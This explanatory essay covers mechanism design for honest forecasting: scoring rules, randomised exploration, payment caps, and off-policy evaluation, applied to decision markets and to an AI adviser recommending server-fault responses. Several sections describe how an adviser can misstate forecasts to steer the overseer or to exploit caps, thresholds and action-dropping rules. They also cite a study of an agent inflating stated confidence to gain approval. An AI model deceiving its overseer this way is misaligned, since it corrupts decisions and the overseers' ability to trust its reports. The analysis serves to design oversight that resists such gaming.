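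If G is the sum of the rows' expected scores, we get back the simple formula. G can also count some rows more than others, which amounts to multiplying the score for each action by a positive weight. For example, an overseer that cares a lot about rerouting could count that row double. The weights must not depend on the table, and several shortcuts are safe or unsafe depending on whether they meet this condition.

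With a single adviser there is a narrow exception, because the decision rule uses the same table that the overseer scores. Under Theorem 4.4, the rule can give an action probability zero at tables where G is flat in every entry of that action's row. For example, the adviser could lose 2p² points for its forecast p that wiping will work, and gain 4p/R points if the overseer wipes the server and it works. An adviser that believes the probability is q expects 4pq − 2p², which is highest at p = q. At a forecast of exactly zero both terms are zero, so the overseer can give wiping probability zero. An adviser that believed wiping had a 95% chance of working would give up 1.805 points in expectation by reporting zero.

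With a forecast of 0.1%, however, the requirement applies again. Theorem 4.3 shows that every table that lets the overseer skip an action has another table arbitrarily close to it that doesn't. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has any practical use, and it has none for wiping servers, since nobody expects a wipe to fail every time.

### The procedure

For each fault, the overseer does five things.

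1. It announces the list of responses, the scoring formula and the promise that every response on the list will have some chance.
2. It collects the forecast table and accepts no revisions.
3. It computes a probability for each response and writes all of them to the log, next to the table.
4. It draws a response with a random number that neither side controls, and carries it out.
5. Once the outcome is known, it scores the row for that response and divides by the logged probability. The other rows score nothing.

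With the probabilities above, a random number below 0.97 could mean a restart, 0.97 to 0.98 a rollback, 0.98 to 0.99 rerouting, and anything higher a wipe. If the number is 0.974 and the rollback works, the adviser receives 0.92 / 0.01 = 92 points.

The overseer doesn't have to publish the exact decision rule in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that it can read the table first and then choose any probabilities, as long as none is zero and it uses the same probabilities to weight the scores. The overseer can therefore use its judgement, but it has to express that judgement as probabilities before the draw, because it is too late to set them once it has seen which response came up.

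### Scoring only the random rounds

There is a simpler design that needs no division. On most faults the overseer uses the forecasts however it likes and scores nothing. On a small share that a random draw picks out, it ignores the table, chooses a response at random and scores the forecast for that response. Hanson suggested a version for markets in 2006, quoted in *Decision Selection Bias*: roll two dice, and if both show one, flip a coin to decide the policy. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes cancelling the bets 99.9% of the time and deciding at random the other 0.1%. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate.)

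The design is strictly proper because the chance that a row counts is fixed before the adviser reports. If the overseer sets aside 4% of faults and splits them equally among the rows, each row counts with probability 1%, and an honest adviser's expected score is 0.01 × 2.985. In the terms of Theorem 4.2, every row has weight 0.01. The overseer could make the weights unequal by picking wipes less often, as long as it fixes the shares in advance.

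Both designs lead to the same number of inferior actions, about 100 rollbacks, 100 reroutings and 100 wipes over 10,000 faults. Dividing by the probability lets the overseer score all 9,700 restarts, while the simpler design lets it score only about 100 of them. But with the simpler design, the overseer never has to know how likely it was to make its ordinary choices. That is a large advantage if a human team makes them, because a team that restarts the server after a ten-minute argument can't say what the chance of a rollback was.

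Traders worry that the bets would rarely count. A $10,000 subsidy that pays out 0.1% of the time won't attract attention, so *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests putting up $10 million, which an insurer should cover for little more than $10,000. A commenter there suggests running 1,000 markets at once and cancelling all but one. Others object that traders would want more than a thousandfold payout for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Multiplying an AI adviser's reward by 1,000 costs nothing, but the wait between scored rounds would still be long.

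Whoever writes the list of actions can abuse it in either design. For example, they can enter a favourite action twice under slightly different names, which gives it two chances in a uniform random draw. The overseer should finalise the list before asking for forecasts, and someone with no stake in the outcome should check it.

### When the probabilities are wrong or unknown

A logged probability can be wrong because of a software bug or because an engineer steps in. Suppose the log gives wipes a 1% chance, but an engineer flips a coin for each one and cancels about half, leaving those faults unscored. The row for wiping then counts half as much as it should. This gives the adviser no reason to misreport, because the weight still doesn't depend on what it reports.

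But the adviser gains by exaggerating if the engineer cancels a wipe whenever the forecast for it is below 90%. An adviser that believes a wipe would work 80% of the time scores 0 for reporting 80%, and 0.66 on average for reporting 90%. Its forecasts for wiping will rise and cluster just above the engineer's threshold.

The overseer can detect both problems from the log. With a 1% chance and 10,000 faults, it should see about 100 wipes, give or take 20. If it sees 50, something is wrong with the probabilities. It should also count wipes separately for high and low forecasts, since cancellations that depend on the forecast are the dangerous ones.

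If the probabilities are unknown, the scores can't be divided by them. Boeken and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the weighted score, one that is right on average, would be enough, but it is unclear whether one exists. They instead remove the advantage of easy questions directly. When the true chance is p, the usual squared-error penalty for a forecast f averages (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The adviser can reduce the second term only by steering towards predictable actions. They therefore estimate that term and subtract it, which leaves the forecast's own error, (p − f)², which they call the divergence.

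Suppose the overseer takes action a a total of n times under one forecast, and it works in a share p̂ of them. The estimate of the divergence is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

The observed share p̂ differs from the true chance p by luck, which adds p(1 − p)/n to the first term on average. The second term averages exactly p(1 − p)/n, so subtracting it removes this excess on average. For example, if the adviser forecasts 70% for restarts and 6 out of 10 work, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9 = −0.017. A single estimate can be negative even though the long-run average can't be.

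An honest adviser therefore expects a penalty of zero whichever action the overseer takes, and no false table can do better. The overseer then averages the estimates over actions, weighting each one by how often it took that action. It does not need to know why it took each action that often.

The formula needs at least two observations of every action, because with only one, n − 1 is zero and a single result can't show how much results vary. Even in a batch of 100 faults, an overseer with a 1% chance of wiping the server each time will wipe two or more only about a quarter of the time. All the observations must also come from the same kind of fault under the same forecast table, so the method suits an adviser that issues one table for each type of fault better than one that writes a new table for every incident. The method still requires full support, meaning that the overseer gives every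 action a nonzero probability. If the overseer never takes an action, a false forecast for it doesn't lower the adviser's score, so the adviser is indifferent between honesty and steering.

### Capped weights

A score a hundred times the usual size can destabilise a training run, so engineers are likely to cap the weights. If the cap is 20, the favoured response still counts in full, but a response with a 1% chance counts for only 0.2 of its full value (0.01 × 20). An honest adviser's expected score is then 0.58 + 0.2 × 2.405 = 1.06. If the adviser instead understates restarts and rollbacks so that the overseer favours rerouting, its expected score is 0.82 + 0.2 × 1.805 = 1.18, so steering again scores higher than honesty.

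Raising the cap shrinks the lies that benefit the adviser but doesn't eliminate them. With a cap of 90, the same lie no longer benefits it. But if the adviser lowers its forecast for restarts from 70% to just under 65%, rollbacks look slightly better, and it expects 2.750, compared with 2.745 for honesty. The penalty for a misreport grows with the square of its size, so when two actions are nearly tied, the adviser can change the choice with almost no penalty. Any cap low enough to matter leaves some case in which the adviser gains by doing this.

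The problem arises because the probabilities depend on the table. If they are fixed in advance, a cap only changes the rows' relative weights, and honesty is still the unique best report. If they do depend on the table, the overseer should keep every probability high enough that the cap never applies. If the only worry is that the numbers are large, the overseer can multiply all the scores by 0.01 without changing the incentives.

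A cap is recognisable in the data because the adviser's forecasts are accurate for the favoured response but err in a consistent direction for its closest rivals.

### Dropping an action on the adviser's word

Removing a dangerous action from the list once the adviser has called it hopeless is meant as a safety measure, but it can reward the adviser for lying. Suppose the overseer ignores any response with a forecast below 30% and scores the rest with the Brier score, which is zero at best and otherwise negative, divided by the probability as before. An honest adviser expects a score of −0.51 over the four rows. If it reports 20% for restarts, rollbacks and rerouting, the overseer drops all three and wipes the server, and the adviser expects −0.05. False forecasts can therefore get a server wiped on every fault, at a cost of 100 units each time, which no false table could do when the overseer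 simply took the response that looked cheapest.

The quadratic score distorts forecasts in the opposite direction. An honest row always earns at least 0.5, so the adviser wants every row to count. If it believes a response has a 10% chance, it earns nothing for that row by reporting 10%, but 0.74 by reporting 30%. Adding a constant to a scoring rule normally doesn't affect incentives, but when the adviser can choose which rows count, the constant determines whether it hides actions or oversells them. In either case, forecasts will bunch on one side of the threshold.

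An overseer can still refuse to wipe servers at all, but it must decide this from its own knowledge before it asks for advice, and it then gets no incentivised forecast for wiping. The rule can be looser when there are competing advisers.

### An overseer nobody believes

An overseer that has already read a table forecasting a loss of 106 units from a wipe has every reason to ignore a draw that selects the wipe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment to follow the draw may not be credible. If the adviser expects the overseer to back out, it treats the probability of a wipe as zero, and the proof about actions that never happen applies in full, regardless of what the log records.

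The overseer can make backing out difficult by letting software carry out the draw and having a third party supply the random number after the table is final. It can also publish how often it has followed through, though this record takes a long time to build for an action with a 1% chance. For a model that learns from rewards, actual practice matters more than promises, because training never corrects a forecast for wiping if nobody ever carries out the wipes. Either way, the problem would show up as forecasts that become less accurate for actions the overseer is reluctant to take but stay good for the others.

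Following through doesn't help if the adviser gains from the decision itself. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that states how confident it is before it acts. An overseer approves the action if the stated confidence is high enough, and the agent earns a reward for the task only if it gets approval. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the agent believes 80%. Claiming 90% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01, so it will exaggerate whenever approval is worth more to it than that. The overseer can divide its own scores by a probability, but not what the agent gains from acting, and Lovén and colleagues conclude that the remedy of Chen and colleagues is unavailable here. Where approval rises smoothly with stated confidence, giving accuracy more weight reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. One of their two solutions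 is to separate the roles. For server faults, one model would make the forecasts and another would do the repairs, and the forecaster would get no reward when a repair goes ahead.

### What an action causes and what choosing it reveals

Randomising also prevents an overseer from being misled by an honest adviser's forecasts. Suppose engineers wipe a server only when they notice signs of a failing disk. These faults are the hardest to fix, so wiping might fix 60% of them, although it would fix 95% of faults picked at random. An adviser scored on these cases would honestly forecast 60%, and an overseer who applied that figure to all faults would underestimate how often wiping works.

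Statisticians write the two quantities as P(fix | wipe) and P(fix | do(wipe)). Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin does little. If the overseer picks its response at random, the choice gives no information about the disk, so the two quantities are equal. Dividing each score by the logged probability of the response has the same effect, as long as that probability accounts for everything that influenced the choice. For example, an overseer that is more likely to wipe servers with failing disks must log the higher probability for those servers.

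People have long argued about this problem in decision markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised it in 2015, and Dynomight revived the debate in 2025. Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Traders overpriced the trick coin because the organisers were going to reveal its nature, but a market's own price can give traders the same kind of information. Suppose bets on a bent coin go ahead only if the price ends above 50 cents. A trader who gives heads a 40% chance should bid more than 40 cents, because the bet counts only if other traders, who may know more, think heads is more likely.

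Hanson still relies on good timing, and adds that organisers who don't know when they will want to decide can hold a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a case in which the distortion makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but says such cases are rare. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* similarly objects that the trick-coin experiment depended on artificial conditions, such as exactly known odds.

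*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias is normal, because traders' own beliefs can produce it without any outside information. The essay imagines a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only in good times, they will expect higher welfare if it is approved, bid up the contract conditional on approval, and so get the bull built. The essay offers little evidence from practice. It cites Ford's internal markets, where traders were too optimistic about low-priced car features, but Ford may have cancelled those bets because it never showed the features to customers.

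If some decisions are randomised, dividing each payout by the probability that the decision had in that case removes the link between good times and approval. The essay also claims that randomising can't fix the markets, because deciding 5% of cases by coin flip weakens this link by only 5%. That is correct for contracts that pay at face value, but not for weighted ones. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad, and the bull lowers it by 2 in both. Apart from the coin flips, the market approves the bull in good times and rejects it in bad, so approval has a probability of 97.5% in good times and 2.5% in bad. At face value, average welfare is 97 with approval and 61 with rejection, so the bull appears to raise welfare by 36. When each case is divided by its probability, good and bad times count equally, and the averages are 78 and 80, which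 correctly shows that the bull lowers welfare by 2.

The essay makes two objections to paying out only in random rounds. The first is that traders will take account of how the organisers use the prices in the other rounds. This is wrong, because traders get their money back in those rounds and so have no reason to. The second is manipulation, which is a real concern. Suppose two firms want a government contract, and officials pick the one with the higher price 80% of the time when the bets don't count. With 1% random rounds, the worse firm could stake almost 160 times the contract's value on its own success and still break even, because it would lose the stake only 0.5% of the time. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* answers that if everyone's stakes are larger in proportion, other traders have as much to gain from correcting a false price as they would in an ordinary market. That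 holds if they can find the capital. The manipulation objection doesn't apply to an AI adviser whose only reward is its score, because it has no contract to win.

Dynomight calls the flaw fixable, but always at a cost. Hanson agrees, writing in *Futarchy Details* that making trades conditional on a random pick, perhaps 1% of the time, clearly settles the doubts, at "a real cost". To reduce that cost, *Decision Selection Bias* proposes that organisers randomly reject 5% of the changes they would otherwise make, but never adopt one at random, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Organisers can then learn what happens without the changes they favour, but not what the changes they turned down would have done. A reader points out that the price conditional on rejection is still biased unless the bets count only when the rejection was random, because the random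 rejections are mixed in with many deliberate ones.

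## Set the exploration probabilities and price them

The exploration cost of one decision is a sum over the inferior actions. Each contributes its exploration probability d times its gap Δ:

cost per decision = sum of d × Δ

If the overseer of the server faults takes each inferior response 1% of the time, the bill looks like this.

| Response | d | Δ | Cost per fault | Cost over 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
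| Roll back | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Reroute | 1% | 4 | 0.04 | 400 |
| Wipe and rebuild | 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Total | 3% | | 1.05 | 10,500 |

Wiping makes up a third of the exploration but 95% of the cost. The adviser that lied to steer the overseer towards rerouting cost 40,000 units a year. Getting an honest forecast for every response costs about a quarter of that.

### No minimum in principle

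Any exploration probability above zero keeps an adviser honest if it has exact beliefs and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average score. Misstating the forecast for a rollback by 10 percentage points lowers that average by 0.02, whether the overseer rolls back 1% of the time or once in a million faults, because dividing the score by d offsets the rarity of rollbacks. Chen and colleagues therefore note that the overseer can take its preferred action with a probability arbitrarily close to one. No scheme minimizes the loss from exploration, since halving every d always reduces it further, but at d = 0 the incentive to be honest disappears.

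Forecasters need to trust that no probability is zero, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes. That trust is harder to earn when the probabilities are tiny. If the chance of a wipe were one in a million per fault, the overseer would have only a 1% chance of wiping at least one server in a year, so its log would usually look the same as the log of an overseer who never wipes servers.

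### The payment cap

Small probabilities also mean large payments. With the quadratic score, an adviser can earn up to 1/d points from a wipe, which is 100 points at d = 1% and 1,000 at d = 0.1%. The average payment for an honest table stays at 2.985 points per fault, but the standard deviation rises from about 16 points to 51. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) also lists volatile rewards and large worst-case losses for the overseer as the drawbacks of small probabilities.

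Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, derive a decision rule from this limit, which they call approx-max. Let b be the most the overseer is willing to pay on any one decision, and let M be the most it could owe for an action before weighting. Dividing by the probability turns M into M/d, which must not exceed b:

M / d ≤ b, so d ≥ M / b

The overseer works out this minimum for every action and adds them up. If the total is more than 1, no decision rule fits the budget. Otherwise, the overseer gives the remaining probability to the action it likes best. This is the best it can do, because the average payment to the adviser doesn't depend on the probabilities and the overseer can only improve its chance of taking the best action.

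The quadratic score lies between −1 and 1, so M is 1 point. With a cap of 100 points, every response needs a probability of at least 1%. The four minimums use up 4%, and restarts get the remaining 96% on top of their own 1%, for a total of 97%.

| Payment cap | Minimum d | Chance of a restart | Cost per fault | Cost per year | Average wipes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 70% | 10.5 | 105,000 | 1,000 |
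| 100 | 1% | 97% | 1.05 | 10,500 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.105 | 1,050 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.97% | 0.0105 | 105 | 1 |

With a cap of 10, the loss from exploring is more than twice the loss from the steering it prevents. The minimum probabilities add up to more than 100% if the cap is below 4. The rows at the bottom of the table have small losses, but an overseer who wipes one server a year will wait a very long time for evidence about wiping.

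Chen and colleagues wrote the rule for a market, where M is the most that the final forecast can gain over the opening one. Taken literally, their formula gives probability zero to an action whose forecast nobody has changed, which leaves that row with no incentive. The overseer can avoid this by setting M to the largest gain that any forecast could make, so that no report can lower the minimum probability. Chen and colleagues also state a corollary that the overseer's worst-case loss is unbounded if a rule lets some action's probability come arbitrarily close to zero. For a fixed M, this follows because M/d exceeds any budget once d is small enough.

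For an AI adviser, the budget isn't money, and the overseer can scale all the scores down. But rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the largest reward for a wipe and the largest for a restart, which is 97 to 1 at d = 1%. Choosing a cap therefore means deciding how uneven a reward the training can tolerate.

If the adviser gains from the decision itself, the overseer may need to raise the stakes, which leaves less room under the cap. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows that higher stakes can outweigh any limited interest in the decision, but can't make up for an adviser's influence over how its own advice is judged. Suppose an adviser can get a rollback chosen by understating a restart's chance of success by just over 5 percentage points. This lowers its expected score by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 points. If the change of response is worth 0.02 points to the adviser, the overseer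 has to quadruple all the scores to deter the lie. Under the same cap of 100, each minimum probability then rises to 4% and the exploration cost to 4.2 units per fault, while the mistake this prevents would lose only 1 unit. The overseer would lose far less by finding an adviser with no interest in the decision.

### A lower weight for the expensive row

The overseer can weight the rows unequally, as long as it fixes the weights before it sees the table. If the score for wiping counts a tenth as much as the others, its largest unweighted payment is 0.1 points, and a cap of 100 allows a probability of 0.1%. The exploration cost falls from 1.05 to 0.15 units per fault, or from 10,500 to 1,500 units a year.

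A risk-neutral adviser with exact beliefs is still honest about wiping, but its incentive is weaker. An error of 10 percentage points in that row now lowers its score by 0.002 points on average instead of 0.02. This is a problem if the adviser has to work to find out how well wiping would go, because it will put its effort into rows where accuracy adds more to its score.

### Excluding an action in advance

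The overseer can also remove wiping from the list before it asks for forecasts, which saves 10,000 of the 10,500 units. The AI then has no incentive to forecast wiping honestly, but its incentives for the other three forecasts don't change because the overseer scores each row separately.

It is best not to ask for the excluded forecast, because an unscored forecast of 95% looks exactly like a scored one, and an engineer might rely on it in an emergency.

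Sometimes the overseer's cost figures alone justify excluding a response. Even a wipe that is certain to work costs more than a restart that is certain to fail, so an overseer that only wants to choose between these four responses would spend 10,000 units a year on a forecast it can't use. Rerouting, by contrast, costs 8 units if it works and 28 if it fails, so whether it beats a restart depends on the forecasts.

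The answer can change when the stakes are higher. Suppose an unfixed fault in a payment system costs 200 units instead of 20. With the usual chances of success, rerouting has the lowest expected cost, at 28 units, and wiping costs 115, so wiping 1% of the time adds an average of 0.87 units per fault. But suppose that in some faults the other three responses each have only a 30% chance of working. The best of them, a restart, then has an expected cost of 140 units, 25 more than wiping. If honest forecasts are the only way to recognise these faults, exploring wipes lowers the average cost once such faults make up more than about 3% of the total. The overseer should therefore decide on exclusions separately for each type of system, before it sees any forecasts.

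### Advisers who dislike risk

The prices so far assume that the adviser cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how the quadratic score can fail when the adviser also dislikes risk. An investor pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (report − result)²], where the result is 1 if a project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while a report of 50% pays 75 for certain. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

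Chen and colleagues assume risk neutrality and call the assumption arguably reasonable where the expert's reward is relatively small. But weighted scores for rare actions aren't small. Suppose the adviser's utility from a payment z is −exp(−θz), the form that Liu and Saona use, where θ measures its risk aversion. With θ = 0.01, the adviser is nearly risk-neutral over small sums and values a 50% chance of 1 point at 0.499 points, but it values a 50% chance of 100 points at only 38.

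Suppose also that the overseer has fixed the exploration probabilities in advance. Only one row pays out, so the adviser can choose its best report for each row separately. If it believes that a response has probability q of working, then setting the derivative of its expected utility to zero gives a best report r that satisfies

ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(r / (1 − r)) = (θ / d) × (4r − 2)

The risk aversion θ appears only in the ratio θ/d, so making a response one-tenth as likely distorts its forecast as much as making the adviser ten times more risk-averse. An adviser that believes wiping works 95% of the time reports 83% if d is 1%, and 57% if d is 0.1%. Its forecast for restarts, which the overseer chooses 97% of the time, stays at 70%. If the probabilities depend on the table, a risk-averse adviser may also try to steer the overseer towards a less risky set of payments. Dividing by the probability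 removes the motive to steer only if the adviser cares just about its average payment.

If the overseer knows the adviser's attitude to risk, it can correct for it. Liu and Saona describe an established method, which is to choose each payment so that its utility to the adviser equals the proper score. Here that utility has to equal the score divided by d. Large payments lose much of their value to a risk-averse adviser, so the cap becomes tighter. With θ = 0.01, a payment of 100 points is worth (1 − e⁻¹) / 0.01 = 63 points on a scale where small payments count at face value. This raises the minimum probability from 1% to 1.6% and the exploration cost from 1.05 to 1.66 units per fault.

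If the overseer doesn't know the adviser's attitude to risk, fixed payments for each outcome can generally reveal only whether the adviser rates success as more likely than failure. To get an exact probability, the overseer can pay with chances to win a prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), the adviser wins a fixed prize if its forecast error is smaller than a random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize. Because there are only two possible prizes, the adviser's best strategy is to maximize its chance of the larger one, whatever its attitude to risk.

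The lottery works with exploration too. Suppose the smaller prize is zero, the larger is b points, and the score is between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error. The adviser then wins the larger prize with probability score / (b × d). A probability can't exceed 1, so d must be at least 1/b, the same minimum as for a risk-neutral adviser. With a prize of 100 points and 1% exploration, an honest adviser wins on about 3.5% of faults.

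Human experts and traders are most likely to need these corrections. A training algorithm that maximises average reward is risk-neutral unless its engineers cap the large rewards.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Multiplying d by Δ treats one large loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total, which is a mistake when a single loss can end the business. Suppose one wipe in a hundred destroys the only copy of the customers' data and ruins the company. If the overseer wipes servers 1% of the time, each fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, and the company has a 37% chance of surviving a year of 10,000 faults. At d = 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of surviving one year but only a 37% chance of surviving ten. Any fixed probability above zero makes ruin almost certain eventually. To keep the total risk near 1%, the overseer could wipe only about one server ever, which would provide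 almost no evidence about the forecasts.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the same complaint about most learning algorithms with formal guarantees, which essentially try every behaviour and assume that all mistakes are recoverable. They study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and aims to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that, in the worst case, such an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor.

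A mentor can replace exploration when the aim is to act safely. But the mentor only says which action to take, not what a wipe would have done, so the overseer still can't score the adviser's forecast of the wipe. The overseer should remove any action that could end the business from the list in advance. If it needs an honest forecast for such an action, it must check the forecast without taking the action, for example by testing on a spare machine.

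### A decision market for replications

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues paid for exploration in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used a market to decide which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat. For two weeks in 2021, 162 researchers traded on whether each result would replicate, meaning a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the other 17.

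A correct share in one of the 24 experiments at the extremes paid 1 token. Two of the other 17 were picked at random, so each had a 2/17 chance of selection. A correct share in either of those two paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens, and shares in the remaining 15 paid nothing. A correct share was therefore worth 1 token on average, whatever the experiment's final price.

Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest (33%). Neither of the two picked at random did, so 14 of the 26 replicated overall (54%). The correlation between prices and results was 0.51. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. Holzmeister and colleagues treat a probability between 0.5% and 5% as only suggestive evidence, and they also caution against drawing firm conclusions from such a small sample.

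We can't tell from the study whether the random picks made the traders more honest, because there was no comparison market without them. In a survey before the market opened, the traders estimated the chances with no reward for accuracy, and their average estimates predicted the results almost as well as the market did, with a correlation of 0.48. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest simple polls as a cheaper alternative. That seems sensible for researchers with little reason to mislead anyone, but less so for a model whose training reinforces whatever raises its score.

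The two random slots were expensive, costing at least $3,827 before bonuses and the researchers' time. One went to an experiment on networks of people, which took 2,001 participants in 28 sessions, according to the study's supplement. The other took 1,826 participants, and the team paid every participant at least $1. Together, the two replications used about 13% of the project's participants for 2 of its 26 slots.

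The exploration cost in the sense of d × Δ was lower than this, because the team learned that two more published results failed to replicate. It gave up only the extra value that two experiments of its own choosing might have had. One random slot would have been enough to give every experiment a chance of being picked. Using one slot would have halved the cost of the random replications on average, while doubling the payout on the random pick from 8.5 tokens per share to 17.

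## Work out how many decisions the evidence takes

An ideal adviser needs no evidence from the overseer to be honest about wiping servers, because it maximises its average score and a false forecast lowers that average however rare the wipes are. Nobody else can see that average. An overseer auditing the adviser, or an algorithm training a model, has only the scores that actually came up. If the overseer wipes 1% of servers, 99% of those scores carry no information about wiping. An overseer that wants to check a forecast, as well as give an incentive for honesty, has to work out how many faults the check will take.

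### Scores as off-policy estimates

Statisticians have studied this problem under the name off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one way of choosing actions would perform from data gathered under another. They call a way of choosing actions a policy. The logging policy produced the data, and the target policy is the one they want to evaluate. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a film recommender. The service could try a new policy on its users, but that exposes them to an untested system, so it would rather use the logs of the old one. The standard estimate multiplies each logged reward by how much more often the target policy would have taken that action:

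estimate = average of (target probability / logging probability) × reward

The overseer's scoring formula is an example of this. If the target policy takes each of the four responses to a server fault a quarter of the time, and the reward is the adviser's score s for the response taken, then each fault contributes 0.25 × s/d, a quarter of its inverse-weighted score. The average weighted score, which is the total for all four rows, is therefore four times an off-policy estimate of the adviser's average score if the overseer used each response equally often.

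The overseer can therefore also score a forecast table that nobody submitted at the time. It looks up that table's row for the response it carried out, scores the row, and divides by the probability with which it actually chose that response. The overseer can test a new model on last year's log this way, provided the model hasn't seen the outcomes.

### The noise in a weighted score

Dividing by d keeps the average right but makes the scores noisy. With probability d the overseer takes an action and the adviser receives s/d, and otherwise that action contributes nothing. The average of the square is d × s²/d², or s²/d. Only one action happens per fault, so these squares simply add up:

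variance per decision = sum of (average of s²) / d − (average total score)²

In the server example, with an honest table and a 1% chance for each inferior response, the restart contributes about 0.5 to the sum, the rollback 69, rerouting 90 and wiping 97. Subtracting the square of the average, 2.985², leaves a variance of 248, or a standard deviation of about 16 points. Forecasting 85% for the wipe when the truth is 95% lowers the average by 0.02. The overseer would need about 2.5 million faults, or 250 years' worth, for that drop to equal two standard errors.

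Almost all of that noise has nothing to do with the wipe forecast, and the overseer can get rid of it by scoring both tables on the same faults and subtracting. The difference is zero unless the overseer wipes the server. With two outcomes, the quadratic score is 1 − 2(y − r)², where r is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true chance is p and the false forecast is p + δ, the honest forecast wins by

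2δ² − 4δ(y − p)

This averages 2δ², and its square averages 4δ²(4p(1−p) + δ²). Dividing the score by d divides the average square by d too. Over n decisions, the average difference is still 2δ², and its standard error is close to the square root of 4δ²(4p(1−p) + δ²)/(dn). (The exact variance is smaller by 4δ⁴ per decision, which hardly matters when d is small.) Setting the difference equal to z standard errors and solving for n gives

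n = z² × (4p(1−p) + δ²) / (d × δ²)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1, z = 2 and d = 1%, n is 40,400 decisions, and the action in question is taken in about 404 of them.

At z = 2, the honest forecast gets the better score about 98% of the time. An auditor could instead ignore the scores and compare the forecast with the share of wipes that worked. After 404 wipes, that share has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 10-point error in the forecast equals four standard errors. An auditor who flags gaps of more than two standard errors would catch it about 98% of the time. After 100 wipes, the same two-standard-error threshold would catch it about half the time.

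Predictable outcomes need fewer observations because their variance, p(1−p), is smaller. These counts assume a 10-point misreport of each response and use its true chance of success as p.

| Response | True chance of a fix | Times the overseer must take it | Faults needed | Exploration cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 70% | 340 | about 350 | 0 |
| Roll back | 80% | 260 | 26,000 | 260 |
| Reroute | 90% | 148 | 14,800 | 592 |
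| Wipe and rebuild | 95% | 80 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The overseer doesn't know the true chances beforehand, so it should plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, and may then need fewer decisions than planned.

### A smaller probability buys delay

The exploration cost for this evidence is the number of decisions times d times the gap Δ. Since n has d in its denominator, d cancels:

total bill = z² × (4p(1−p) + δ²) / δ² × Δ

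At the planning figure, that is 404 × Δ. For wiping, it looks like this.

| Chance of a wipe | Faults needed | Time at 10,000 faults a year | Wipes | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,040 | 5 months | 404 | 40,400 |
| 1% | 40,400 | 4 years | 404 | 40,400 |
| 0.1% | 404,000 | 40 years | 404 | 40,400 |
| 0.01% | 4,040,000 | 404 years | 404 | 40,400 |

Lowering d from 1% to 0.1% cuts the yearly exploration cost by nine tenths, but the overseer also learns less each year. It has to explore for ten times as many years to gather the same evidence, so the total cost doesn't change.

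Slow evidence may never arrive, because no web services company will run the same software on the same machines for 40 years, and a forecast of how wiping would have gone on the old machines is of little use. Meanwhile, any error keeps costing money. Suppose a badly trained adviser understates the restart's chance of success by 30 points and steers the overseer to rerouting, so that restarts happen only 1% of the time. An error that large takes about 41 restarts to expose, or 4,100 faults, and the overseer loses about 16,000 units by then. With d at 0.1%, the same 41 restarts take 41,000 faults, and the loss exceeds 160,000 units.

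The overseer can reduce the total damage only by asking for less precision or by finding a less damaging way to observe the action. If the overseer can tolerate an error of 20 points, 104 wipes are enough. Detecting an error of 5 points takes about 1,600 wipes, and detecting an error of 1 point takes 40,000.

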